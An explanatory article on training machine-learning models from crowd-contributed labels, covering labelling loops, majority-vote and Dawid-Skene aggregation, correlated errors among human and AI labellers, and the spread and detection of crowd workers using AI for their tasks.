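# Training machine-learning systems from crowd contributions, and how far the resulting models can be trusted

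## How people's contributions train and test a learning system

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs acquire their behaviour from data. Its most familiar form, supervised learning, uses examples already labelled with an answer, such as a photograph labelled "zebra" or an email labelled "spam". A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs come close to those answers. The result is a model, which can, for example, output a species name for a photograph that nobody has looked at.

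The answers used to train and test a learning system very often come from large numbers of people who each contribute a little. Vaughan (2018), in *Making Better Use of the Crowd*, applies the word "crowdsourcing" to all such work, paid or voluntary, expert or not. Vaughan notes that crowds generate the data that train models and also evaluate and debug the trained models. A contributor is anyone who supplies labels, corrections, ratings or judgements for either purpose, and the same person may do both.

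### The loop

Picture a wildlife reserve whose automatic cameras have taken a million photographs, and a group of volunteers who have agreed to sort them by species. The reserve is invented, but the scale is realistic. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images*, estimated that one trained expert would need about 200 full-time working days to label a million such images, which comes to 5,000 a day. Projects that rely on volunteers commonly show each image to between 5 and 20 people, so even at the expert's pace the reserve would need 1,000 to 4,000 working days. The alternative is for the volunteers to label a small part and for a model to extend their work:

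1. Volunteers label a *seed set* of 10,000 photographs, which the team has drawn at random. With five answers to each photograph, that makes 50,000 answers, or ten working days at the expert's pace.
2. The team puts 1,000 of these photographs aside and trains a model on the other 9,000.
3. The model assigns a species to each of the remaining 990,000 photographs, together with a score for its confidence.
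4. Volunteers respond to this output. They may label the lowest-scoring photographs from scratch, or they may see the model's suggested label, a *proposal*, and accept, change or reject it.
5. The team adds the new answers to the training data and trains the model again. One pass of collecting answers, training and applying the model is a *round*, and the rounds continue until the budget or the unsorted photographs run out.
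6. The team tests the model on the 1,000 photographs from step 2 by comparing its labels with the volunteers'.

Building a model up in rounds like this, from a small human-labelled start, is *bootstrapping*. (Statisticians use the same word for an unrelated method of resampling data.)

Yu, Seff and colleagues (2015), in *LSUN*, used a loop of this kind to label 10 million pictures of scenes and 59 million of objects. For a category such as kitchens, they started with tens of millions of pictures from an image search. In each round they drew 40,000 at random and paid people to mark whether each one showed a kitchen. They trained a classifier on 25,000 of the answers, used 5,000 to choose its best version, and used the other 10,000 to set two score thresholds. Of the pictures that scored above the upper threshold, 95% showed kitchens, and only 1% of all the kitchens scored below the lower one.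 The classifier accepted every picture above the upper threshold and discarded every picture below the lower one. The rest went into the next round, until few enough remained for people to label by hand. In verification tests, an average of more than 90% of the accepted pictures belonged in their category, which Yu and colleagues acknowledged was slightly worse than labelling by hand.

Recent training loops have much the same structure. *General Hazard Detection* (2026) describes one that begins with an initial stage, then runs in rounds until the budget runs out, with people annotating the samples the model is uncertain about in each round, and ends with an evaluation on separate data.

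In the reserve, the 9,000 photographs that the model learns from are the *training set*, and the 1,000 that the team sets aside are the *test set*. They are kept separate because a model with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce the answers to its training photographs almost by rote, including the mistakes, so a high score on them is weak evidence that it will label new photographs correctly. *Generalisation* is success on cases outside the training set. How much a project needs depends on its purpose. Yu and colleagues deliberately let their classifiers over-fit, meaning that they tuned them to the pictures they had without regard to any others, because they only wanted correct labels for one fixed collection. Volunteers who only want this year's million photographs sorted are in a similar position, but rangers who plan to run the model on next year's photographs need it to generalise.

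*Humanwashing* (2026), which examines the metaphor of the human "in the loop", accepts that systems which learn from human feedback contain a real loop, but adds that nobody designed such loops to provide oversight. For example, a volunteer who labels zebras in round three improves the model, but labelling gives the volunteer no way to stop a ranger from acting on a bad count.

### What people contribute

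Sorting photographs takes only labels and corrections, but other systems may need written examples, ratings or scenario judgements. A *label* assigns an item to a category, as when someone marks an email as spam. A *correction* fixes a model's output, such as a wrong word in a video's automatic captions. A *written example* is material the contributor composes, often both a question and a good answer to it. A cook might write "What can I use in place of eggs?" and then reply. A *rating* grades an output, as a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer does, or picks the better of two. In a *scenario judgement*, the contributor reads a short account of someone's conduct and decides whether that person acted wrongly. The account might describe a person who finds a wallet, keeps the cash and posts the cards back to the owner.

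These contributions differ in how far anyone can check them. Whether an animal is a zebra doesn't depend on who is looking, and the speaker in the video said one particular word. A thumbs-up records a preference, so a second person with a different preference has not made a mistake. In the wallet case, people disagree about the answer and also about whether there is a correct one. So "the contributors were 95% accurate" is much easier to interpret for photographs than for moral judgements.

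### From a game to paid specialists

The ESP Game, which von Ahn and Dabbish described in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004), was an early demonstration that ordinary internet users could label pictures in bulk. The game paired two strangers at random, showed them the same picture and gave them no way to communicate. They scored when both typed the same word. Since the picture was all they had in common, the easiest way to match was to describe it, and the matching word became a label. Later pairs who saw the picture could not use that word, which pushed them from general terms like "man" towards more specific ones. In four months of 2003, 13,630 unpaid players produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 pictures. Von Ahn and Dabbish then showed twenty of the pictures, with six labels each, to fifteen people who had not played. On average, these people would have used 85% of the labels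 to describe the picture and thought that fewer than 2% had nothing to do with it. One intended use of the labels was to train computer vision systems, which at the time worked poorly outside narrow settings. According to EduTech Wiki's *ESP game* (2013), Google licensed the game in 2006 for its own version, Image Labeler, and closed it in September 2011.

Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, paid its contributors. It was named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human master hidden inside. As Vaughan describes the system, a "requester" posted a small task with a price and could restrict who took it, for example to people in one country or with an approval rate above 97% on earlier tasks. Contributors chose tasks from a list and were paid once the requester approved the result. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still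 Here*, writes as one of the many who relied on the platform as a full-time job. The tasks ranged from surveys to content moderation and AI training, mostly for poor pay. Workers included carers, single parents and people with disabilities who could not easily take other work.

The platform's best-known product is probably ImageNet. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, took nouns from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and gathered candidate pictures for each noun from search engines. Only about one search result in ten was any good, so they paid people on Mechanical Turk to pick out the pictures that showed the right thing, with several people voting on each. The 2009 version held 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories. Many of the categories were more specific than the labels the ESP Game tended to produce, since players in a hurry type "bird" and not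 "sparrow". In 2012 a neural network trained on a thousand of ImageNet's categories won the project's annual contest with an error rate of 15.3%, more than ten percentage points below the runner-up's, and the result set off much of the later investment in neural networks. But people had to check every picture in ImageNet, which took more than a year, and Yu and colleagues cited this labour as their reason for putting a classifier inside the loop.

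Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026, according to its notice *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). The service's website had warned that it would take no new customers from 30 July. Requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject finished tasks, and any they left undecided counted as approved. The closure also removed Mechanical Turk's contributors from two other Amazon services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, which customers had used to send out labelling and review jobs.

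Amazon gave no specific reason for closing Mechanical Turk, as TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) noted. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) quotes the announcement, which mentions only "an assessment". Krista Pawloski, who organises contributors through the advocacy group Turkopticon, told CNBC that the platform had been declining for years while people moved to its rivals, and by 2023 some of those who stayed were using AI models to do the tasks.

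The rivals include firms that recruit by profession. Recruiters now advertise $400 an hour for lawyers to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), whereas a typical Mechanical Turk task paid a few cents. One such firm, Mercor, says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them". The feature describes a Mercor project on which several hundred people were writing questions that a chatbot's users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of the criteria that made the answer ideal. A single task took hours. According to the feature, AI companies pay professionals to write down what makes work in their field good because a computer can check code by running it, but no such check exists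 for a financial analysis or an advertisement.

A company that pays that price for a lawyer's answer is buying a better chance that the answer is right. The expense does not guarantee that the model will reproduce the answer, or that it can handle a legal problem unlike any the lawyer wrote about.

### Three questions about trust

Back in the reserve, the volunteers have finished their last round and the rangers want to know whether they can rely on the model. That breaks down into three questions:

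- Does the model match its contributors?
- Are the contributors right?
- Does the model hold up on cases unlike theirs?

Step 6 of the loop measures the model's agreement with the contributors, which is easy to do. Comparing the model with the contributors cannot show whether the contributors are right. Checking that requires another source of truth, such as a zoologist. Measuring performance on cases unlike the training data requires new photographs, taken in another place or at a later time, with reliable labels.

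Suppose the reserve has two gazelles, Thomson's and Grant's, which look much alike at a distance. (The white of the rump extends above the tail in a Grant's gazelle but stops below it in a Thomson's.) The volunteers label all of them Thomson's. Of the 1,000 test photographs, 50 show a Grant's gazelle and the volunteers have labelled the other 950 correctly, so they are right 95% of the time. The model learns the same mistake from the training labels. It matches the volunteers on 980 of the test photographs, including all 50 that show a Grant's gazelle, and is wrong on the other 20. The team reports 98% agreement, but a zoologist who checked the same photographs would find that only 930 of the model's labels were correct, none of them for a Grant's gazelle. Over the full million, about 50,000 photographs of Grant's gazelles would end up in the wrong folder, and an ecologist working from the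 folders would conclude that the reserve had no Grant's gazelles.

A *shared error* is a mistake that many contributors make in the same way, or that contributors and the model both make. Showing each photograph to more volunteers would not remove it, because the extra volunteers would make the same mistake.

The model's true accuracy can differ from the volunteers' by no more than the share of photographs on which they disagree, because wherever they give the same label, they are either both right or both wrong. Here the volunteers are 95% accurate and the model disagrees with them on 2% of photographs, so the model's accuracy is between 93% and 97%. A team can work out this range only if it knows the volunteers' accuracy, which the agreement score does not measure.

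Agreement with the volunteers' labels can also rank a worse model above a better one. The team trained a second model on the zoologist's labels, and it correctly identifies every animal in the test set, including the Grant's gazelles. Measured against the volunteers' labels, it scores 95%, three points lower than the model that has never identified a Grant's gazelle.

Deng and colleagues estimated that 99.7% of ImageNet's pictures were correctly labelled, averaged over a sample of 80 categories, after an independent group of people had checked each picture. For "cat", that is strong evidence that the contributors were right. "Burmese cat" is harder to recognize, and Deng and colleagues show six people giving conflicting answers about the same few pictures. If the checkers knew no more about cat breeds than the contributors did, then for such categories the figure partly measures agreement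 between the two groups.

Suppose the volunteers learn about the rump patch and correct all their labels, and the team retrains the model. It now matches their labels on 98% of the test photographs, and those labels are right, so the model does well on both agreement and correctness. A neighbouring reserve then borrows it. The cameras there stand in forest and take most of their pictures at night, in grey infra-red. That reserve also has leopards, which the first one lacks, so the model has no leopard category and labels every leopard as something else. It might get 700 photographs in 1,000 right there. The original test would not have shown this drop, because the test set came from the same million photographs as the training set.

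A *distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. It can happen even when the cameras stay in place. Miao and colleagues tried out their own model in Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique. By the time the next batch of photographs came in, leopards had returned on their own and conservationists had reintroduced African wild dogs.

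## Combining several people's answers into one label

The volunteers gave five answers for each photograph in the seed set, but training the model requires one label for each. A majority vote is the usual way to choose it. How much more accurate the vote is than a single answer depends on how accurate the contributors are and whether they make the same mistakes.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

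Suppose three contributors independently say whether a photograph shows a zebra, and each is right 80% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. Exactly one is wrong with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384, since any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is right in both cases, so its accuracy is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, or 89.6%. With five contributors, the majority is right if no more than two are wrong. The probabilities of zero, one and two mistakes are 0.3277, 0.4096 and 0.2048, which add up to an accuracy of 94.2%.

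Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the general formula. For an odd number n of contributors with accuracy p, add up C(n, i) × pⁿ⁻ⁱ × (1 − p)ⁱ for every number of mistakes i below n/2, where C(n, i) counts the ways of choosing who is wrong. It gives these accuracies:

| Accuracy of each contributor | 3 answers | 5 answers | 11 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |
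| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75.3% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 92.2% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | over 99.9% |

Extra answers help most when contributors are moderately good. If contributors are wrong more often than right, adding more of them makes the vote less accurate. A vote can also be less accurate than its best contributor alone. For example, three people with accuracies of 65%, 80% and 95% reach only 91% by voting.

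Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the contributors are independent, meaning that for a given true label, one person's mistake makes another's no more likely. The volunteers' shared error on Grant's gazelles, which make up 5% of the photographs, violates this assumption. If each volunteer is still right 80% of the time overall, five volunteers together are right 92.1% of the time instead of 94.2%. The gap widens as the group grows. Twenty-five volunteers would be right more than 99.9% of the time if they were independent, but at most 95% of the time if they share this mistake. The vote on a Grant's gazelle will often be unanimous, so a team that rechecks only split votes will often miss the error.

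### Estimating who is reliable

A majority vote counts a careless volunteer as much as a careful one. A team could easily weight volunteers by their accuracy if it had the right answers, but it is collecting labels because it doesn't have them. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for medical records, where several doctors had taken the same patients' histories and nobody knew the true facts.

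Their method gives each contributor a table of error rates. It has a row for each true label and a column for each possible answer, and each entry is the rate at which the contributor gives that answer when that label is true. The method also gives every item a probability for each possible true label. It fits the tables and the probabilities by alternating between them, a procedure called *expectation-maximisation*:

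1. Start with provisional labels, usually from a majority vote.
2. Treat these labels as true and fill in each contributor's table by counting. Count how common each label is as well.
3. Go through the items. For each possible true label, multiply its frequency by the rate at which each contributor, according to the tables, gives the answer they actually gave. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
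4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the provisional labels, so that a photograph with a 70% chance of showing a topi counts as 0.7 of a topi. Stop when the numbers barely change.

If votes are weighted by each person's accuracy, one careful person can outvote two careless ones. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl are sorting photographs of topi and hartebeest, two similar antelopes that are equally common in the reserve. On both species, Ann is right 95% of the time, and Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time. In 1,000 photographs, Ann will be right and the other two wrong on about 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 152. Ann will be wrong and the other two right on about 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 18. So when Ann says "topi" and the others say "hartebeest", the animal is a topi in 152 cases out of 170, or 89%. Over the whole collection, a majority vote would be right 82% of the time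 and a weighted vote 95%.

The team doesn't know these accuracies, but it can work them out from how often people agree. Ann agrees with Ben on 59% of the photographs, and with Carl on 59% too, while Ben and Carl agree on 52%. If two people with accuracies a and b make errors independently and agree at a rate r, then 2r − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1). Here 2r − 1 is 0.18 for each pair that includes Ann and 0.04 for Ben and Carl. Multiplying the two equations that involve Ann and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.18 × 0.18 / 0.04 = 0.81 for Ann, so 2a − 1 = 0.9 and a = 95%.

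The square root could also be −0.9, which would make Ann right 5% of the time and Ben and Carl 40%. Both solutions fit the answers equally well. The method reaches the sensible solution because it starts from the majority vote, and therefore assumes that most people are right more often than not.

The alternating procedure, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", reaches the same result gradually. Measured against the majority vote, Ann looks 83% accurate and the other two 76%, because Ben and Carl's joint mistakes count as correct. On the first pass, the procedure therefore gives the disputed photograph only a 33% chance of being a topi. The next four passes raise this to 43%, 47%, 50% and 52%, and after many more it settles at 89%.

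The result also depends on how common each label is. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) works through a case in which one contributor's label gets a probability of 0.89 even though two others chose the alternative. That label is four times as common as the alternative, and if the two were equally common its probability would be about 0.66. The paper also shows why a full table is better than a single score. The calculation cancels the answers of someone who says "hartebeest" nine times in ten whatever the animal, because they contain no information. But it can learn as much from someone who always swaps the two names as from a perfect contributor, provided that few others do the same.

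Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to the meanings of 45 English words in context, with up to 25 contributors labelling each sentence. The method assigned most labels with high certainty, even for words on which trained labellers had agreed poorly, and the answers cost less than half as much as the conventional approach. But the method calculates that certainty itself, so the figure is only as reliable as the method's assumptions. Vaughan cites a 2017 comparison of seventeen algorithms built on the same framework. The best algorithm varied by dataset, and the original performed fairly well.

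### When the method fails

Like majority voting, the method assumes independence. Applied to the reserve's gazelles, it would label none of them as Grant's and rate the volunteers as excellent at recognising Thomson's.

A rule for combining labels can go wrong if it assumes that labellers make mistakes independently, even when it uses the correct error rates. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three AI labellers, two of which tend to make the same mistakes. The rule counts their agreement as two separate pieces of evidence and picks the opposite label from a rule that allows for the overlap.

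Two contributors are also too few, because their answers give one rate of agreement, which isn't enough to work out two accuracies. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which combined the answers of two AI classifiers, started the procedure from 400 labels made by people. With 50 species, each volunteer's table has 2,500 entries, and someone who has labelled 40 photographs hasn't given enough answers to fill it. The original model also treats every item as equally hard, although a blurred animal at dusk is harder to identify than a clear one in daylight.

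### Early evidence on non-experts and repeated labels

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, compared paid non-experts on Mechanical Turk with experts. They collected ten answers to each item in five language tasks and paid about $26 for 21,690 labels. When contributors rated the emotions in newspaper headlines, the average of four non-experts matched one expert, though for fear even ten fell short. When they judged whether one sentence follows from another, the majority of ten agreed with the expert labels 89.7% of the time. In a third task, contributors chose the meaning of "president" in 177 sentences, and their vote differed from the expert label on one. The expert label for that sentence, which nine of the ten contributors had rejected, wrongly made the Egyptian president the head of a company.

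Snow and colleagues also weighted contributors by their record on examples that experts had labelled. In the simplest version, a vote has a weight of log(a / (1 − a)), where a is the contributor's accuracy, so Ann's vote would count as much as about seven of Ben's. A fuller version, with separate error rates for each true label, raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the sentence task and 3.4 on a task about the order of events.

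Paying for another answer about the same item leaves less money for labeling new ones. Sheng and colleagues tested this tradeoff on twelve datasets by flipping correct labels at random. In their mushroom data, with 100 examples and labels that were right 60% of the time, getting more answers for the same examples improved the trained model more than labeling new examples did. With 50 examples and labels that were right 80% of the time, labeling new examples helped more.

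Sheng and colleagues also found that choosing which items to ask about again improves the resulting models. Disagreement among the answers is a poor basis for that choice. If people are right 60% of the time, a 600-to-400 split makes the majority answer almost certain, while three identical answers leave a 23% chance of error. The best rule combined the uncertainty left by the answers with the uncertainty in a trained model's predictions. With people who were right 60% of the time, models trained on the resulting labels averaged 79.5% accuracy, compared with 73.7% when every item received the same number of answers. The mistakes were random flips, so the experiments included no shared errors or hard items, both of which the researchers expected in practice.

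### AI models as additional labellers

Cost is the obvious reason to add AI models to the group. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) cites a 2023 result in which ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd contributors at a thirtieth of the price. Researchers have since applied the older methods to models. In *Label Curation Using Agentic AI*, Ghosh, Divaaniaazar and colleagues (2026) used Dawid and Skene's method to combine the answers of three to seven AI labellers for pictures and videos. It was between 1.4 and 5.8 points more accurate than a majority vote on all four datasets, although its precision was lower on three of them. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) estimate each person's reliability while a crowd tells a learning program which of its actions were right, but they have so far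 tested this only with simulated people.

Models that share training data also share mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% expected from independent models with the same error rates. The effective number of independent votes is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Here ρ was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. For human contributors on the same kind of task, Kohli reports 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. Dawid and Skene's method and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap in accuracy, even with access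 to the correct answers.

The "correct answer" in that test was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which those people had disagreed. Some of the models' shared errors may therefore be defensible readings of unclear sentences. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, also found shared errors when models chose the better of two responses. Five small models, each prompted in two ways, produced ten votes per pair, worth about 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate, but made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have.

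Mixing strong and weak models gave more independent votes, but the three strong models alone were slightly more accurate (93.3% against 91.5%). Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy and shared mistakes on a small set of examples with trusted labels, then using the results to choose a voting rule. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid and Skene's method, or a related method that accounts for how hard each example is, when agreement between models is low. That advice is sensible, but labels still need checking when agreement is high.

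None of these panels mixed models with people. Adding a model whose mistakes differ from the volunteers' could improve the combined label more than adding a sixth volunteer would, but it would help little if the volunteers were already copying their answers from that model.

### Disagreement that is not error

All these methods assume that each item has one right label and that anyone who gives another has made a mistake. That is reasonable for a zebra. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on labelling quality, interviewed ten researchers who had labelled data, and distinguished five ways in which labels go wrong. The examples here are new:

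| Source | What has happened | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The contributor did not follow the instructions | A tired volunteer marks an empty frame "zebra" | Retrain, give feedback or remove the contributor |
| Ambiguity | The instructions do not settle the answer | Nobody has said whether a carcass counts | Rewrite the instructions or categories |
| Impossibility | The item lacks the necessary information | The picture shows only a blurred tail | Reprocess or drop the item |
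| Subjectivity | The answer depends on values or beliefs | People differ on whether keeping the cash from a found wallet is wrong | Rewrite the instructions or categories |
| Identity | The wrong kind of contributor answered | A chatbot fills in a survey of human preferences | Remove those answers |

Managers who treat all disagreement as error may refuse to pay people who did nothing wrong, and if the instructions were vague, the next group will disagree too. A "cannot tell" button helps distinguish unclear instructions from pictures that are impossible to label. Asking the same person again some weeks later helps distinguish a settled opinion from a careless mistake. Yet Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported such a repeat check.

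The remedy for subjectivity is the least convincing of the five. A rule that keeping cash is wrong whenever it is illegal would make the answers more consistent, but the labels would then record the law rather than what people think.

Harvey and colleagues argue that teams should treat labelling as measurement: define the concept, design a procedure to capture it, apply the procedure, and examine the results. Agreement is evidence of *reliability*, meaning that repeating the measurement would give the same result, but it doesn't establish *validity*, meaning that the labels capture the intended concept. One interviewee's team, marking sexual stereotypes in trial transcripts, agreed more when they labelled whole exchanges instead of single sentences. But they could then no longer count how often a lawyer had repeated an insinuation, and the repetition mattered to its effect on listeners. The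 interviewees were all researchers in North America, and Harvey and colleagues don't test whether their remedies work. The distinction between reliability and validity doesn't depend on the interviews, since the volunteers who agreed about every Grant's gazelle gave reliable labels that were wrong.

### One label or a distribution

A team can also keep the spread of answers and train on "60% wrong, 40% not wrong". Dawid and Skene's method produces percentages too, but those measure uncertainty about a single fact. If there is a 60% chance that an animal is a topi, more independent answers should push that figure towards 0 or 100%. If 60% of people think that keeping the cash is wrong, more answers will only make that estimate more precise. Dawid and Skene's method would treat the other 40% as unreliable and give less weight to their answers on the next case.

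The case for a single label is mostly practical. A photograph has to go into one folder, and a test is easier to score against one answer. Several of the researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed that some of their items were truly ambiguous, but needed one label for the next stage of their work. Measuring the distribution of opinion also takes many answers. If opinion divides 60 to 40, most members of a group of five will hold the minority view almost a third of the time. Even with 100 answers to each item, as in the dataset Kohli used, the figures describe only the population that the contributors came from.

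A single label makes a 51–49 split look the same as a unanimous vote. Sheng and colleagues trained models either on the majority label or on copies of each example, one for each label it received, weighted by that label's share of the answers. The weighted copies usually did better when contributors were 60% accurate, but no better when they were 80% accurate. Every item in the experiment had one true answer, so the result supports keeping the spread of answers to guard against mistakes, but doesn't show how well a model can learn a real division of opinion.

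A team can decide how to combine the answers after collecting them if it stores each one with a code for the person who gave it. It can then compute a vote, a weighted label or a distribution. If it keeps only the majority labels, nobody can recover the individual answers.

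## Contributors who use AI for the work, and contributors who leave

A contributor with 500 photographs to label can paste them into a chatbot and submit its answers. If two of the three people who label a photograph use the same model, and it gives them the same answer, that answer always wins the majority vote. The vote is then only as accurate as the model, even though the team has paid for three labels.

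### Why copied answers are hard to outvote

Careless contributors also make a vote less accurate, but their mistakes fall in different places and partly cancel. Suppose 25 people say whether a photograph shows a zebra. Fifteen of them judge independently and are right 80% of the time, and the other ten flip a coin. The majority is right 97.7% of the time. If the ten copy a model that is right 80% of the time, the majority is right only 88.0% of the time, even though each copier is far more accurate than a coin. When the model is wrong, all ten copiers are wrong together, and at least 13 of the other 15 people have to be right to outvote them. (In a group of three the order reverses: two coin-flippers bring the majority down to 65%, two copiers only to 80%.)

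Weighting people by their estimated reliability can make the combined labels less accurate when some of them copy the same model. Suppose Ann tells topi from hartebeest correctly in 95% of photographs, and Ben and Carl each do so in 60%. If Ben and Carl start copying one model that is also 60% accurate, each still agrees with Ann on 59% of the photographs, but they now agree with each other on all of them. Under Dawid and Skene's assumption that people make mistakes independently, these agreement rates imply that Ben and Carl are 100% accurate and Ann is 59% accurate.

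### How common it is

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made the first well-known estimate of how common AI use is among crowd workers, about six months after ChatGPT's release. They paid 44 people on Mechanical Turk $1 per summary to summarise medical abstracts, and trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written for an earlier study. The classifier marked 46% of the 46 new summaries as AI-written at a probability threshold of 50%, and 33% at a threshold of 98%. The sample was tiny, and they chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a model.

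In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task with 168 people on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers, and estimated AI use at about a third (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). They then tried to reduce it among 720 more people. The estimate was 28% when the instructions didn't mention AI, and 16% when the researchers told people not to use it and showed the abstract as an image to prevent copying.

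Asking people directly gives a similar figure. In a survey on Prolific, 34% said they had used AI to help answer open-ended questions (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025, *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*). About 800 people took part, fewer than 10% used AI very often, and the most common reason for using it was wanting help to express a thought (Zulkey, 2024, *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*). People probably underreport their AI use. In the 2023 experiment on Prolific, only 11 of the 31 people whose summaries showed near-certain signs of AI use admitted to it.

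How much contributors use AI seems to depend heavily on the platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin gave the same five-minute survey about drones to about 50 people on Mechanical Turk and 50 on Prolific in the summer of 2025, a year before Mechanical Turk closed. They flagged anyone who admitted using AI, who copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted an answer to every open question. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Organised groups may account for some of the Mechanical Turk figure, since 40.8% of participants there had closely related internet addresses.

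Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from a crowd. Of those 100, 44 had seen AI use in their data. This is a share of researchers and is a poor guide to the share of answers that involved AI. It may be too high, because people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. It may also be too low, because some of the other 56 may have missed AI use in their data. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% had seen it.

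### Dismissals and deliberate bad ratings

Higher pay and stricter contracts have not stopped contributors from using AI for the work. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. The contractors judge and criticise ChatGPT's answers, and the rules forbid them to use AI. Two of the three said that people had lost their jobs for breaking the rule. One of these two had been fired, and supplied an apparent termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which recruits specialists. Mercor replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using AI models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule. Neither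 the contractors nor Mercor gave a rate of rule-breaking.

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, described sabotaging the work, sometimes by choosing at random and sometimes by picking the worst response on purpose. The contractor doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of others were rating too. The effect depends on how many people rate each item. In a group of five who are each right 80% of the time, replacing one with somebody who always picks the worse response lowers the majority's accuracy from 94.2% to 81.9%. If only one person rates each comparison, the saboteur's choices enter the training data with nothing to offset them.

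### Detecting copied answers

Most detection relies on style and speed. Of the 44 researchers who had seen AI use, 28 cited unusually fast completion and 28 cited a recognisable writing style. Speed is a doubtful sign, since Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took longer than the others (a median of about ten minutes compared with six), though the difference was not statistically significant. Style was a better sign. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of the suspects answered "sphere" or "spherical", while most other people said it was round or a circle. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspects named a scientist, compared with only one of the other people.

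Such habits change with each new model, and contributors can learn to hide them. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, the people who check OpenAI contractors' work must not explain why they suspect somebody, or use automatic detectors, which the document describes as unreliable. In 2023 GPTZero, one of the best-known detectors, caught only six of ten summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues had generated with ChatGPT. Their own classifier was right at least 97% of the time in tests, but only on the task they had built it for.

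Blocking copy and paste removes the most useful evidence of AI use and doesn't always improve the answers. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29% of the responses were useless, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) warn that AI agents can now complete a whole study in a browser, from the consent form to the last question. They expect an arms race between detection and evasion.

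Text detectors can't help with multiple-choice answers, because the label "topi" looks the same whether it came from a person or a model. Any evidence has to come from the pattern of a contributor's answers over many items. *Peer prediction* methods score people by how well their answers fit with other people's, without knowing the right answers. The ordinary versions reward people who copy from an AI model, because their answers fit with each other very well. To correct for this, *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) has the team collecting the data put the same questions to an AI model and count only the agreement between contributors that the model's answers don't explain.

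The team first sorts the questions into groups by the model's answer. Within each group, it compares how often a contributor agrees with a randomly chosen peer on the same question with how often the contributor's answer to one question matches the peer's answer to a different one. In symbols, the score is

S = Σₖ P(k) × (Bₖ − Cₖ)

where k runs over the model's possible answers, P(k) is the share of questions on which the model answered k, Bₖ is the rate of agreement on the same question, and Cₖ is the rate of agreement across different questions. With more than two possible answers, "agreeing" covers any pair of answers x and y that occurs on the same question more often than chance would predict, meaning that P(x, y | k) is greater than P(x | k) × P(y | k).

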